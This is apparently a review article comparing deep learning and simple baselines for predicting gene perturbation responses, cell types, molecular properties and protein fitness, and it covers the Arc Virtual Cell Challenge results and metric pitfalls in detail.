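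Miller, Mejia and colleagues (2025) make the broadest claim in favour of deep models in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*. They tested 13 metrics on 14 datasets, using negative controls, which contain no information about the specific perturbation, and positive controls, which should be close to the best possible prediction. A well-calibrated metric clearly separates the two. Weighted and rank-based metrics did this consistently, but ordinary squared error and Pearson delta often did not. On the well-calibrated metrics, deep models beat the mean, control and linear baselines, and in some cases the additive baseline on pairs of perturbations. Bo Wang, one of scGPT's developers, is a co-author, so a replication by an unconnected team would be valuable.

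The closest study so far, *Signal, Bounds, and Baselines* (2026), is less favourable to deep models. It also weights or selects the affected genes and calibrates each score against reference points, but it compares deep models with a series of increasingly capable linear models. On seven datasets, deep models often still failed to beat the linear ones by a meaningful amount. The two studies used different datasets and baselines, so better metrics alone evidently don't guarantee that deep models win.

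New metrics can also have faults. Panagopoulos and colleagues found one in precision, which here means the share of a model's top predicted genes that are also among the top observed genes. To decide which predicted changes are statistically significant, the scoring software copies a model's single prediction many times and compares the copies with the control cells. Because the copies are identical, they count as very consistent evidence in the statistical test, even if the predicted change is tiny. With 100 copies and 100 control cells, the copying multiplies the test statistic by about 7.6 without adding any information. Increasing the number of genes considered from 50 to as many as 4,000 changed which method came first on precision in 86.7% of comparisons, but in no more than a third on the other three metrics.

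### Replies from the critics

In a talk titled *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) responded to both *Systema* and Miller and colleagues. They listed the drawbacks of each way to score a model, including the ones they had used themselves:

| Choice | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Mean squared error | Sensitive to extreme values |
| Correlation of expression levels | Usually very close to 1 |
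| Pearson delta, measured from the control | A shared shift helps the mean baseline |
| Pearson delta, measured from the average perturbation | Harder to interpret, with no obvious baseline |
| Whether a prediction is closest to the right perturbation | Depends on how similar the perturbations are |
| Share of true interactions found | Works only for pairs of genes |
| Scoring all genes | Noise can drown out the signal |
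| Scoring the most active genes | These may not be the relevant ones |
| Scoring the genes that changed most | Includes no unaffected genes |

Scoring only the genes that changed has a serious drawback, because a model can wrongly predict changes in thousands of other genes without lowering its score. Weighted error has a milder version of this problem, because it gives unaffected genes very little weight. A biologist who used such a model to choose which genes to study could waste a lot of time on false positives.

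Palla, in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*, agrees that the new metrics are better at detecting mode collapse, but objects that they depend on the dataset. Researchers have to choose which perturbations to average for the reference. If they include the test perturbations, information about the answers leaks into the evaluation. If they include only the training perturbations, the reference changes with every split of the data, so scores from different splits are hard to compare. Palla also points out that this setup differs from how people want to use the models, which is to run experiments on a computer instead of in a laboratory.

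The critics' best evidence is the interaction test, in which no deep model beat the baseline that predicts no change. A model with a poor average error could still have done well on this test. The test concerns only the largest departures from the additive prediction, so thousands of unaffected genes can't explain the result.

A shared shift might explain part of it. If A and B both trigger the same stress response, adding their effects counts that response twice, so the real result will look like a buffering interaction. That would favor the no-change baseline, which in effect predicts buffering everywhere. It wouldn't explain why the deep models were usually wrong when they predicted synergy. But all of these models were trained in their usual way, so the test doesn't show how a model trained on a weighted error would do.

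### Separating easy perturbations from hard ones

An average over a test set can hide the cases in which a deep model helps. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* (2026) introduces Baseline Saturation, which is calculated for each perturbation as the share of the range between a negative and a positive control that a suitable simple baseline covers. Across nine CRISPR datasets and six kinds of prediction task, simple baselines nearly solved about 40% of the cases, while about 30% were resistant to them. The resistant perturbations tended to have effects that differed most from the dataset's average.

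On these resistant cases, scGPT, GEARS and a third deep model, PRESAGE, were better than the baselines at predicting which genes would respond and in which direction, but not how strongly. This advantage could disappear in an overall score. For example, if a model gains 0.10 on the resistant 30% of cases and loses 0.05 on the other 70%, its average falls by 0.005.

This result calls for some caution because selecting the cases on which a baseline did badly favours almost any method that makes different errors, even one that is no better overall. Choosing the cases with one half of the cells and scoring the models on the other half would remove the part of this effect that comes from measurement noise. A method can also beat a failed baseline and still predict poorly. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) reports that recent foundation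 models scored about as well as simpler methods (ridge regression, CPA and the mean), and that every method lost most of its accuracy on perturbations whose effects were unlike any in the training data.

There may be no single best model. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared six published models and three baselines on new cell lines, donors, genes and drugs, and the rankings changed markedly with the metric. When the models predicted how immune cells from unfamiliar donors would respond to interferon, all nine had correlations above 0.9, but only about 35% of the 50 genes they predicted would change most were among the 50 that did.

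For new drugs, CPA and the latent additive network predicted the direction of about 81% of the significant changes correctly, but their predicted responses were on average less than 30% of the real size. This is to be expected from models whose predictions stay close to the average under uncertainty. A linear model got the overall size about right, but it predicted the direction correctly only 49% of the time, no better than chance.

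Mao and colleagues also trained one deep model, PRNet, with two different objectives. Switching from squared error to an objective that compares whole populations of cells raised its accuracy on direction (whether a gene goes up or down) from 79.3% to 88.0%, but lowered its overlap with the 50 most affected genes from 14.4% to 4.4%. A researcher should therefore use the squared-error version to find the genes a drug affects most and the other version to predict whether a particular gene goes up or down.

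The choice of test cases can matter as much as the choice of metric. Some benchmarks turn the task into classification, such as predicting whether a gene goes up or down. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen (2026) tested a majority vote, which predicts whichever answer was most common for a gene in the training data. It was right 62–80% of the time on curated benchmarks, which had some of the data filtered out, but its performance collapsed on the full data. The curation had therefore made the task look much easier. Easy test sets don't explain all of the success of simple methods, though, because a nearest-neighbour method still matched systems based on large language models on the full data and remained competitive with leading deep models at predicting effects in another cell line.

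### What both sides can accept

The two sides are now closer than they first appeared. By the time *Nature Biotechnology* published the study by Miller and colleagues in 2026, the wording of its title had changed from deep models "do outperform" baselines to they "can". Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze list the shared shift as a drawback of Pearson delta. Both sides can accept that beating the mean on that metric is weak evidence that a model has learned what a specific gene does, and that losing to the mean on unweighted error doesn't prove it has learned nothing. They can also accept that researchers should report several metrics, each with a negative and a positive control. They still disagree about how often deep models keep their lead when compared with a strong simple method, such as a random forest with good information about genes, instead of an average.

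## What did open competitions on unseen cells show?

In the competitions, the most accurate predictions for unseen cells started from real measurements in other cells, which the leading teams then adjusted statistically. Neural networks often helped with the adjustment, but a team could rank near the top without a large pretrained model. Even the winner of the 2026 contest closed less than half the gap between the accuracy of the mean baseline and that of a repeated experiment.

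The evidence comes from the Virtual Cell Challenge, an annual contest started in 2025 by the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California. According to the institute's *Arc's Virtual Cell Initiative*, the challenge was inspired by CASP, a long-running contest in protein structure prediction.

### Why hidden data is stronger evidence

Researchers who benchmark their own model choose the data, the metric and the competing methods, and they can keep adjusting the model after they see its score. Even honest researchers who try twenty versions and report the best one will usually overstate its accuracy, and few people spend weeks tuning a rival method. In a contest, the organisers choose the data and the metric, contestants can't see the answers, and each method has a team that wants it to win. Arc Institute based the final ranking in 2025 only on a test set that it released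 one week before the deadline.

In *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report that the benchmark they built for the 2026 contest was misleading. They applied a copy of the official scoring method to two public cell lines that they had kept out of training. These lines resembled the training lines, and every perturbation in them had a strong effect. The resulting scores were about three times too high and had a correlation of only 0.24 with the official ones. The correlation rose to 0.88 after the team switched to a less familiar cell line and matched its noise to that of the contest data. The team needed official results to discover the problem, which developers who work alone don't have.

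The same caution applies to CellGemma, a language model from Google DeepMind and its collaborators that was trained on more than 564 million cell profiles. Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, report that the model recovered 49% of the achievable signal across 32 held-out settings, compared with 33% for a mean baseline. That is a large advantage, but it was measured on the developers' own benchmark. They also tested some predictions in the laboratory and found compounds that helped engineered immune cells kill thyroid cancer cells. Because the experiment came after the predictions, it also tested the model on unseen data, and it shows that some of the model's suggestions work. To show that the model was needed, the experiment would also have to test suggestions from a simpler method.

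### The 2025 contest

For the first contest, Arc's researchers reduced the expression of 300 genes, one at a time, in a line of human embryonic stem cells called H1, and sequenced about 300,000 cells. Contestants received the results for 150 perturbations as training data, while another 50 were used for the live leaderboard and 100 for the final test (Kasianov, 2025, *Arc Institute Opens Virtual Cell Challenge With $175K in AI Benchmarking Prizes*). The test therefore used new perturbations in the same cell line. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions, and more than 300 submitted final entries.

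Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* (2025) describes the three metrics:

- **Perturbation discrimination score:** whether each prediction is closer to the true response to its own perturbation than to the responses to the others.
- **Differential expression score:** whether the model identifies the genes that went up or down significantly.
- **Mean absolute error:** the average size of the error across all genes.

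Almost all models did worse than the baseline on mean absolute error. The scoring treated any result worse than the baseline as equal to it, so a team already doing worse could make its errors much larger without lowering its score. The leading teams concentrated on the other two metrics.

This made it worthwhile to exaggerate predictions. The discrimination score measured distance by adding the absolute differences over all genes. Suppose the true responses of two genes are (2, −2) for perturbation A and (0.2, 0.2) for perturbation B. A model predicts (0.5, −0.5) for A, which is in exactly the right direction but a quarter of the right size. Its distance is 3 from A's true response and only 1 from B's, so the prediction counts as a mismatch. If the team multiplies the prediction by ten, to (5, −5), the distances become 6 and 10, so A becomes the closest match, but the mean absolute error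 doubles from 1.5 to 3.

This works in general because, for a large enough multiplier c, the distance between a prediction p and a true response t becomes:

c Σ|pᵢ| − Σ sign(pᵢ) tᵢ

The first part is the same for every true response, so the ranking depends only on how well the true changes match the predicted signs. A model can therefore score well after this rescaling even if it predicts the sizes badly, but it still has to predict the signs well.

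Other tricks required less biology. In *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans*, claudiachu99 describes one that exploited the differential expression score. Genes that were very active in control cells were much more likely to count as changed, whichever gene Arc had perturbed. Arc had also published the number of cells and the typical amount of RNA per cell for each perturbation, which roughly indicated how strong the effect was. The contestant used these two numbers to estimate how many genes would change, then predicted changes in that many of the most active genes. This gave a differential expression score of 0.239, up from 0.18 for an earlier attempt that copied the training perturbation with the most similar cell count and RNA amount.

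gmdbioinformatics (2025), in *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, reports that simple transformations, such as taking logarithms, could multiply a score several times over. Random data transformed in this way sometimes outscored the top models. Arc updated its software to block one version of this trick, but claudiachu99 found a way around the check. Hidden data makes it hard to fit the answers, but it doesn't protect against a badly designed metric.

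The top entries were more serious than this. The winner, from the company BioMap, combined a pretrained single-cell model with protein embeddings and simple statistics from the training data, such as how often each gene had changed. The team told Arc that "purely AI-based approaches did not consistently outperform statistical baselines" on two of the three metrics, so it gave the network those statistics as inputs. The runner-up used a fairly plain neural network. Third place went to a statistical method that averaged the responses measured in other cell lines, weighting similar lines more heavily, and rescaled the result to suit the discrimination score.

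Arc also added a Generalist Prize for the best average rank on seven metrics, partly because mean absolute error no longer affected the leaderboard. Altos Labs won it with a generative neural network pretrained on about 7 million cells. This win is the best result for deep learning in the 2025 contest, because a team can't easily win on seven metrics by exploiting one of them.

But a regression model came close. Turbine, the company behind one of the earlier benchmarks, entered a method from 1970 and reports that it finished 15th of 337 teams and third on the generalist leaderboard. In *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025), Turbine explains that the team used no pretraining and ignored the individual cells. Cells with the same perturbation were so alike that the 300,000 cells amounted to about 300 useful data points, one for each perturbation. Most of the model's predictive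 power came from a few related experiments in other cell lines, whose data took weeks to clean and align.

Other contestants had similar experiences. pablormier, in *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge*, describes a lightweight model that trained in minutes. nathanlapierre731428, in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, reports that none of his deep learning attempts beat his kernel ridge regression, a penalised regression that can also fit curves. These accounts show that a small model could reach the top 5% against well-funded competitors. But they come from people who did well with simple models or gave up on complex ones, so we can't infer from them how simple models did on average.

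### The 2026 task and its scale

The second contest was harder because teams received no perturbation measurements from the cell lines they had to predict. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) calls this a zero-shot task. For each line, Arc supplied only data from control cells and a list of 300 genes to turn down. Three cell lines were used for the live leaderboard and three others for the final test. Teams could train on any other data, public or private.

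Most of the genes were not new, however. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says public data from K562 cells already covered 277 of the 300 test genes. Data from two other cell lines covered 298. The difficult part was working out how a known response would differ in an unfamiliar cell.

Arc replaced the three metrics with six and averaged them. On each metric, predicting the mean response to the 300 perturbations scores 0 and a replicate of the real cells scores 1, much like the skill score with a replicate as its upper limit. The new discrimination metric compares only the directions of the responses, so multiplying a prediction by ten no longer changes it. Wang and colleagues list the final test scores, including these for the top three teams:

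| Metric | Illumina | FlowState | X-team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination between perturbations | 0.831 | 0.836 | 0.735 |
| Squared error, corrected for noise | 0.684 | 0.363 | 0.468 |
| Error on the genes that truly change | 0.440 | 0.329 | 0.304 |
| Direction of the changes | 0.191 | 0.169 | 0.066 |
| Share of changed genes found before too many directions are wrong | 0.429 | 0.313 | 0.319 |
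| Overlap between predicted and real sets of changed genes | 0.064 | −0.002 | 0.067 |
| **Average** | **0.4399** | **0.3348** | **0.3263** |

Most teams did far worse. The median score on the validation leaderboard was 0.071, and 540 of the 1,458 teams scored below 0, so they would have done better by predicting the mean response. The score's definition implies that this mean comes from the hidden measurements, so teams could not have calculated it themselves.

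The mean response was still a weak baseline in that it was hardly better than predicting no change, unlike in the older datasets where many perturbations shared a large shift. Its squared error before scaling was 0.989, compared with about 1 for predicting no change and 0.036 for a replicate. A fairer simple baseline is the average response to the same perturbation in other cell lines. Wang and colleagues submitted such an average early on, and it scored 0.108. That beat the final entries of about 59% of the teams but was less than a quarter of the winner's validation score of 0.472.

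Scores held up fairly well on the new cell lines. Illumina's fell from 0.472 to 0.440, and the median drop was only 0.012 among the 141 teams that scored at least 0.2 on validation and entered the final test. So the better teams had not merely tuned their methods to the leaderboard.

### How the leading teams made their predictions

DeepTech深科技 reports that the top five teams all started from responses measured in other cells and adjusted them to the unperturbed state of the target cell line. The teams differed mainly in their data and in how they made the adjustment.

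Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, used methods that included random-effects meta-analysis, a standard way to combine studies that disagree. In its usual form, each study gets the weight:

wᵢ = 1 / (sᵢ² + τ²)

Here sᵢ² is the noise variance in study i and τ² is the variance of the true effect between studies. Suppose one experiment finds that a gene's expression rises by 1.0, with noise variance 0.1, and another finds a rise of 0.2, with noise variance 0.4. If the true effect is the same everywhere, τ² is 0 and the weighted average is 0.84. If the effect differs between cell lines and τ² is 0.5, the average is 0.68, because even a precise measurement in one line is weaker evidence about the effect in another.

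FlowState was a team of two independent researchers, Sina Khodaveisi and Navid Bagheri, who had no laboratory and used no pretrained foundation model. They collected 222 public datasets from 128 studies, covering 86 cellular contexts, and worked extensively to make them comparable. They then used separate modules to predict the direction of each change, its size and how it varied between individual cells. X-team, from the drug company Xaira, had a foundation model, X-Cell, whose training data included more than 37 million cells. X-team combined its predictions with measured responses and corrected them statistically before submitting them, and finished slightly behind FlowState.

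Since squared error favours cautious predictions, the teams also had to decide how large to make each predicted change. Wang and colleagues give an approximate formula for the error, relative to predicting no change:

error ≈ 1 − 2ρc + ρ²

In this formula, c is the cosine similarity between the predicted and true changes, and ρ is the predicted size divided by the true size. The error is lowest when ρ = c. If c is 0.5, a full-size prediction has an error of 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, the same as predicting no change, while a half-size prediction has an error of 0.75. A team can therefore lower its error a lot by shrinking uncertain predictions, without learning any more biology.

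### A month of AI agents

Wang and colleagues used AI agents to develop their entry, so they have an unusually detailed record of what helped. Over 34 days, the agents ran 4,550 experiments while a researcher steered them with short messages. The campaign cost about $7,700 and raised the validation score from 0.104 to 0.234. The final entry ranked 102nd of 807 teams on the test.

Weighting other cell lines by their similarity to the target and enlarging the predicted effects raised the score to 0.132. The largest gain came after the researcher noticed that the squared-error metric had been 0 in every entry. As in 2025, the scoring software treated any result worse than the baseline as equal to it, so the agents could not tell whether their predicted effect sizes were improving. Once they tracked the raw error and predicted effect size separately from direction, the score reached 0.179. Later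 gains came from giving more weight to responses with stronger evidence and from adding more public data.

The agents also tried neural networks with up to 190 million parameters, and Stack, a single-cell foundation model. Neither replaced the pipeline built on measured responses. That pipeline included a generative neural network that corrected the direction of each response, so the result does not show that purely linear methods are better. The comparison also favoured the existing pipeline, which had been carefully tuned for weeks, while a new model had to beat it within a few attempts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving new approaches a protected period of tuning.

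### Predictions that were too alike

After the contest, Arc found that the leading models had learned little about how cell lines differ, according to DeepTech深科技. For the same perturbation in different lines, predictions from the ten best validation entries had a similarity of 0.77–0.89, compared with only 0.55 for the measured responses. Copying responses from other cells and averaging them would likely produce this result. Noise may explain part of the gap, unless Arc corrected for it, because random error makes measured responses look less alike and averaged predictions contain less of it.

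The models also predicted far too many changed genes. A real perturbation typically changed 22–44 genes significantly, but Illumina's model predicted a median of about 500 and X-team's about 122–136. If 44 genes changed and a model predicts 500, the overlap between the two sets is at most 44/500, or about 9%, compared with about 40% for a replicate. This limit helps explain why the overlap scores in the table are close to zero. A biologist who followed up Illumina's list would mostly be testing genes that did not respond.

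David Burke, a member of Arc's AI advisory committee, said at the award event that current models do not add much to a real measurement from another cell line. The winner scored 0.472 and a plain average scored 0.108, which suggests that careful adjustment raises the score considerably. But much of that improvement may come from better estimates of the shared response, and little from predicting what is specific to a cell type.

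### Did better data or a better model win?

Illumina led FlowState by 0.105, more than five times the gap between second and seventh place. The company had its own Billion Cell Atlas, which measures perturbations in more than 200 disease-related cell lines, and it wrote in the headline of its press release that the atlas had "powered" the win (Illumina, 2026). Illumina sells the machines that produce such data, so it has a commercial reason to credit the data.

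The scores partly support that explanation. About half of Illumina's lead came from squared error alone, while FlowState was slightly better at telling perturbations apart. More measurements of the same perturbation would reduce noise and improve estimates of the size of each change, which is where Illumina was strongest. Its reported statistical methods are also fairly standard. Dibaeinia, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual Cells Need Context, Not Just Scale*, argue more generally that the main obstacle is too little data on different kinds of cells, and that larger models won't solve it.

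However, private data did not guarantee a high score. X-team had its own perturbation experiments and a foundation model, yet two people with public data finished ahead of it. The team in sixth place also used only public experiments. How well a team cleaned its data and adjusted the measured responses mattered too.

Illumina's lead more likely came from its data than its method, but the contest results can't confirm this because the teams differed in both. Running Illumina's method on FlowState's 222 public datasets, and FlowState's method on Illumina's atlas, would test this directly.

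## Do simple models also hold up for cell types, molecules and proteins?

Simple models hold up well for cell types and molecules, and less well for proteins. With plenty of labelled cells, logistic regression identifies cell types about as accurately as foundation models do. A simple model given a list of a molecule's substructures predicts the molecule's properties about as well as nearly all pretrained networks do. For proteins, a regression on the sequence alone comes close to deep models only in the easiest tests, but adding one input from evolutionary data makes it much stronger.

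### Labelling cells

Single-cell foundation models were also meant to automate cell-type annotation, the task of identifying a cell's type, such as T cell or fibroblast, from the expression of its genes. A program learns to do this from cells that biologists have already labelled.

The usual baseline is logistic regression. It calculates a score sₖ for each cell type k, which is a weighted sum of the inputs, and turns the scores into probabilities:

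P(type k) = exp(sₖ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three types, for example, give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%.

Most of the studies below use macro F1, a metric that counts rare types as much as common ones. The F1 score for one type is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of cells given that label that belong to the type, and R is the share of the type's cells that are given the label. Macro F1 is the plain average over all types. If 95% of cells belong to one of two types, a program that always predicts that type is 95% accurate but has a macro F1 of 0.49.

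Boiarsky, Buendia and Sontag, in *A Deep Dive into Single-Cell RNA Sequencing Foundation Models*, compared scBERT and scGPT with logistic regression. They added an L1 penalty, which sets many weights to zero so that the regression uses only some of the genes. Boiarsky (2025) reports in *Machine Learning Methods for Single Cell RNA-Sequencing Data to Improve Clinical Oncology* that logistic regression beat the foundation models on some datasets but not others. It could win even with few labelled cells. Skipping scBERT's pretraining on 1.12 million cells made no difference to how well it labelled cells after fine-tuning, but skipping scGPT's pretraining did make a difference. Boiarsky also found that scBERT's accuracy depended heavily on how many cells it processed between weight updates, so a poor choice of settings can make a deep model look worse than it is.

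*Simple models beat complex AI in cell typing* (Yesil, 2026), a more recent benchmark in *Scientific Reports*, covers 1.3 million cells from six public atlases. Logistic regression scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on all six, using only genes in scGPT's vocabulary. Its probabilities were also reliable, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of at most 1.3 percentage points, while logistic regression on scGPT's embeddings was badly miscalibrated. But each model was trained and tested on cells from the same atlas, which is the easiest version of the task and leaves little room for pretraining to help.

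Souza and Mehta (2026), in *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks*, tested harder versions. For cells from 26 human tissues, they ranked the genes within each cell, selected the genes that differed most between types, used principal component analysis to reduce them to 220 numbers, and applied logistic regression. They gave the embeddings of each foundation model to the same kind of regression. This table compares the macro F1 scores from both studies:

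| Task | Simple method | Deep model |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer atlas (Yesil) | 0.993 | 0.975 (fine-tuned scGPT) |
| 26 human tissues (Souza and Mehta) | 0.887 | 0.911 (TranscriptFormer) |
| Testis cells across eight mammals (Souza and Mehta) | 0.679 | 0.639 (Geneformer) |

The simple method came close on human tissues but did not win, despite the paper's title. Souza and Mehta chose some of its settings on the same dataset, which may have slightly inflated its score, though other settings gave similar results. When they predicted which cells were infected with the virus that causes COVID-19, a similar method scored 0.850, better than most of the foundation models and competitive with TranscriptFormer.

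The result across species is more surprising, because researchers often assume this task needs a complex model. The task is to learn seven cell types from one mammal and recognise them in another. Souza and Mehta used scTOP, a method with no adjustable settings. It converts each gene's rank within the cell to a standard score, so a gene at the 50th percentile gets 0 and one at the 84th gets about 1. The ranks stay the same if a sequencing machine detects twice as much RNA from every gene. scTOP then averages the labelled cells of each type into a reference profile, finds the weighted mix of profiles that best fits the new cell, and chooses the type with the largest weight.

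scTOP was the best method for six of the eight species that supplied the labels, even though it could use only genes that the two species share. Two features of the comparison favour it, however. The foundation models' embeddings went into logistic regression, so part of the gap may come from the classifier and not the embeddings. The version of TranscriptFormer in the test, which scored 0.515, had also learned only from human cells. Its developers have another version, trained on 112 million cells from 12 species, which would be a fairer opponent here.

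### When labels are scarce or missing

Biologists often don't know which types of cell a sample contains, so they have no labels to train on. They can still look for groups of similar cells by using a foundation model's embeddings without further training, called zero-shot use. *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models* (Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues, 2025) tested scGPT and Geneformer this way on five datasets. The simplest baseline used only the 2,000 genes whose expression varied most. Overall, it separated known cell types better than either foundation model. So did Harmony, a statistical method for aligning datasets, and scVI, a smaller neural network trained on each dataset. But scGPT did best on one dataset of blood cells.

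Foundation models should also help remove batch effects, which are differences between experiments that have nothing to do with the biology. scGPT beat Harmony and scVI at this on the two datasets that combined cells from different donors. But its pretraining included both datasets, so leakage may explain the result.

Kedzierska and colleagues then checked how well the models had learned their pretraining task, filling in hidden expression values. When scGPT did not use its embedding of the whole cell, it predicted roughly the average value every time and did worse than the mean baseline. With the embedding, it was only marginally better. More pretraining data did not reliably help either. A version of scGPT pretrained on 33 million cells from many tissues did slightly worse than one pretrained on 10.3 million blood and bone marrow cells, even on other tissues.

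Newer models have not changed this much. In *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking*, Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared 13 foundation models with principal component analysis on more than 50 datasets. In the zero-shot test of grouping cells by type, principal component analysis came second overall, behind SCimilarity, a fairly plain neural network without a transformer. Six of the 13 datasets in this test appeared after October 2025, too late for any of the models to have trained on them. On spatial data, which record where in a tissue each measurement came from, no model beat principal component analysis without further training.

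Pretraining did help when there were very few labels. Hou and colleagues chose five cell types at random and gave each method one labelled cell of each type. A baseline that used the expression values directly was right only 54% of the time, and five of the pretrained models consistently did better. With five labelled cells of each type, the baseline's accuracy rose to 88%, close to the best models. A likely reason is that a single cell's measurements are very noisy. A good embedding removes some of the noise, but so does averaging five cells. Four other pretrained models did much worse than the baseline, so pretraining doesn't guarantee an advantage even when labels are scarce.

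The advantage can last longer on difficult data. *A vision foundation model for single-cell biology via spatial gene cartography* (2026) reports that its model, scVision, scored 0.51 on ovarian cells with fifty labelled cells per type, while the best classical method scored 0.32. The gap is large, but the model's developers ran the test themselves.

### What defenders of the cell models reply

One objection to zero-shot tests is that the developers meant users to fine-tune the models. Fine-tuning does help a lot, but it also removes most of the differences between methods. After full training on labelled cells, most of the models that Hou and colleagues tested were at least 98% accurate, and so was the baseline built on principal component analysis.

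Poor implementation is a more serious objection. Hou and colleagues say they found earlier benchmarks that ran the models incorrectly. *Label Projection*, an open benchmark by Markov, Gigante and Cannoodt, may have this problem. Logistic regression ranks first there on macro F1, and a supervised deep method that combines scANVI and scArches ranks first on accuracy. UCE ranks below a baseline that always predicts the most common cell type. But UCE was one of the better models in Hou and colleagues' few-label test, so it seems more likely that the benchmark runs UCE incorrectly than that UCE learned nothing. The benchmark also has no results for Geneformer or fine-tuned scGPT because those runs failed. Rankings of the foundation models also conflict. *Evaluating the Utilities of Foundation Models in Single‐Cell Data Analysis* places CellFM among the top three for performance and usability combined,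 while Hou and colleagues measured only 81% accuracy for it after fine-tuning.

Defenders of deep models also have evidence from larger datasets. In *scTab*, Fischer, Fischer and colleagues trained models on 22.2 million cells and found that labelling cells across many tissues at once requires a nonlinear model. Their network also improved with more data and more parameters. This is consistent with the results on single tissues, where a linear model has fewer types to separate. Someone who wants one model to label cells from the whole body therefore has a good reason to use a neural network, though not necessarily a foundation model.

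The developers also have other uses in mind. The news report *AI给细胞生物学研究开“外挂”* (张, 2026) describes how researchers used UCE and TranscriptFormer to compare cells across species. They found that sponge cells called choanocytes resemble the neurons of worms and frogs, which may help explain how neurons evolved. Labelling benchmarks don't measure this kind of exploration, but a simple method may be able to do some of it too. To find which genes are active together with particular regulatory genes, Souza and Mehta just counted how often the genes were active in the same cells. TranscriptFormer's developers had presented this task as a strength of their model. Among the 25 top-ranked genes for each regulator, a public database supported 75% of the links found by counting and 62% of those found by TranscriptFormer.

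### Molecules

Chemists want to predict a molecule's properties, such as whether it dissolves in water or is toxic, before making it. The standard baseline starts from a fingerprint, a list of which substructures the molecule contains. A program calculates the common ECFP fingerprint by looking at each atom, then at the atom with its direct neighbours, and then at everything within two bonds. It assigns each fragment a position in a list of, say, 2,048 zeros and changes the zero there to 1. A random forest or a linear model then predicts the property from the list.

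This discards a lot of information. Decane and undecane are chains of ten and eleven carbon atoms, and their boiling points differ by about 22 °C. They contain the same kinds of fragments, so their fingerprints are identical and no model can tell them apart using this input alone. A fingerprint that counts the fragments would distinguish them. The fingerprint also omits three-dimensional shape. A network pretrained on millions of molecules could in principle learn a much richer description.

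Praski, Adamczyk and Czech (2025), in *Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models for Molecular Representation Learning*, compared 25 pretrained models on 25 datasets. They used a statistical model that pools results across datasets to separate real differences from chance. Nearly all the networks showed negligible or no improvement over ECFP, a simple molecular fingerprint. The only one that was clearly better, CLAMP, itself takes fingerprints as input and learns to match them with written descriptions of laboratory tests.

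The comparison concerns embeddings, and fine-tuning the whole network might do better. Most chemical datasets may also be too small for deep models to do well. *A systematic study of key elements underlying molecular property prediction* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) supports this second explanation. The researchers trained more than 60,000 models and found that learned representations did poorly on most datasets and needed large datasets to do well. A chemist with a few hundred measurements should therefore start with a fingerprint, while one with a very large dataset has more reason to try a neural network.

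### Proteins

Deep models are clearly better than simple ones at predicting a protein's structure, but predicting how a mutation changes the protein's function is a separate task. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds. Researchers make many variants of a protein by replacing some of its amino acids, then measure how well each variant works.

The simplest way to give a sequence to a model is one-hot encoding. Each position in the chain gets 20 numbers, one for each kind of amino acid. The number for the amino acid at that position is 1 and the others are 0, so a protein with 100 positions becomes 2,000 numbers. Ridge regression then learns a weight for each amino acid at each position and adds the relevant ones:

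prediction = b + Σ w(position, amino acid)

Like the additive baseline for pairs of genes, this model cannot represent interactions. One-hot encoding also does not capture which amino acids are chemically similar. If no training variant has a change at position 70, the model predicts that a change there has no effect.

Hsu, Nisonoff and colleagues (2022), in *Learning protein fitness models from evolutionary and assay-labeled data*, added one input to this regression, an evolutionary score. The score measures how probable each variant's sequence is according to a separate model trained on related natural proteins. If position 70 is almost the same in every related species, a change there makes the sequence improbable, and the regression can predict that the change is harmful without any measurements at that position. On average, this simple combination outperformed more sophisticated methods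 when few measurements were available. However, the best evolutionary score came from a neural network, so the result doesn't show that linear models are enough on their own.

Protein language models, which learn by predicting missing amino acids in millions of natural sequences, can also provide such a score. They can make useful predictions when no variants have been measured, which one-hot regression cannot do. In *ProteinGym* (2023), a benchmark by Notin, Kollasch and colleagues that covers more than 200 experiments, the better methods that used no measured variants had average rank correlations of 0.4 to 0.5 with the measurements.

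With many measured variants, the answer depends on which ones researchers hold out for testing. If they hold out variants at random, most of the test mutations affect positions that also changed in training, and one-hot regression reaches an average correlation of between 0.5 and 0.6 on ProteinGym. If they hold out whole positions, the correlation falls almost to zero, as the example of position 70 suggests. *Kermut* (Groth, Kerrn and colleagues, 2024) reports correlations above 0.7 on random splits and about 0.6 on held-out positions. It uses a Gaussian process, a classical technique that predicts a new variant from similar measured ones. Here, similarity depends partly on the embeddings of a protein language model and partly on the protein's structure.

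Pretraining helps more for proteins than for cells or molecules, but larger models don't always help more. In *Feature Reuse and Scaling* (2024), Li, Amini and colleagues ran 370 experiments with protein language models and found that pretraining improved almost every task compared with simple encodings of the sequence. On most tasks, however, more pretraining didn't improve results further, because the useful features were basic and the models had learned them early.

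## Do deep models forecast time series better than simple rules?

On average, the best deep models now forecast time series better than simple rules, but their lead is recent and uneven. A time series is a list of measurements at regular intervals, such as a city's hourly electricity use. For decades, simple rules forecast these series about as well as far more complex methods. The leading neural networks of 2026, pretrained on huge collections of series, beat simple rules and classical statistical methods on the main benchmarks. But on long monthly series, a good classical method is still about as accurate as these networks.

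### The simple rules and the usual score

Suppose the last known value is y(T) and we want a forecast ŷ for h steps later. Three simple methods are standard:

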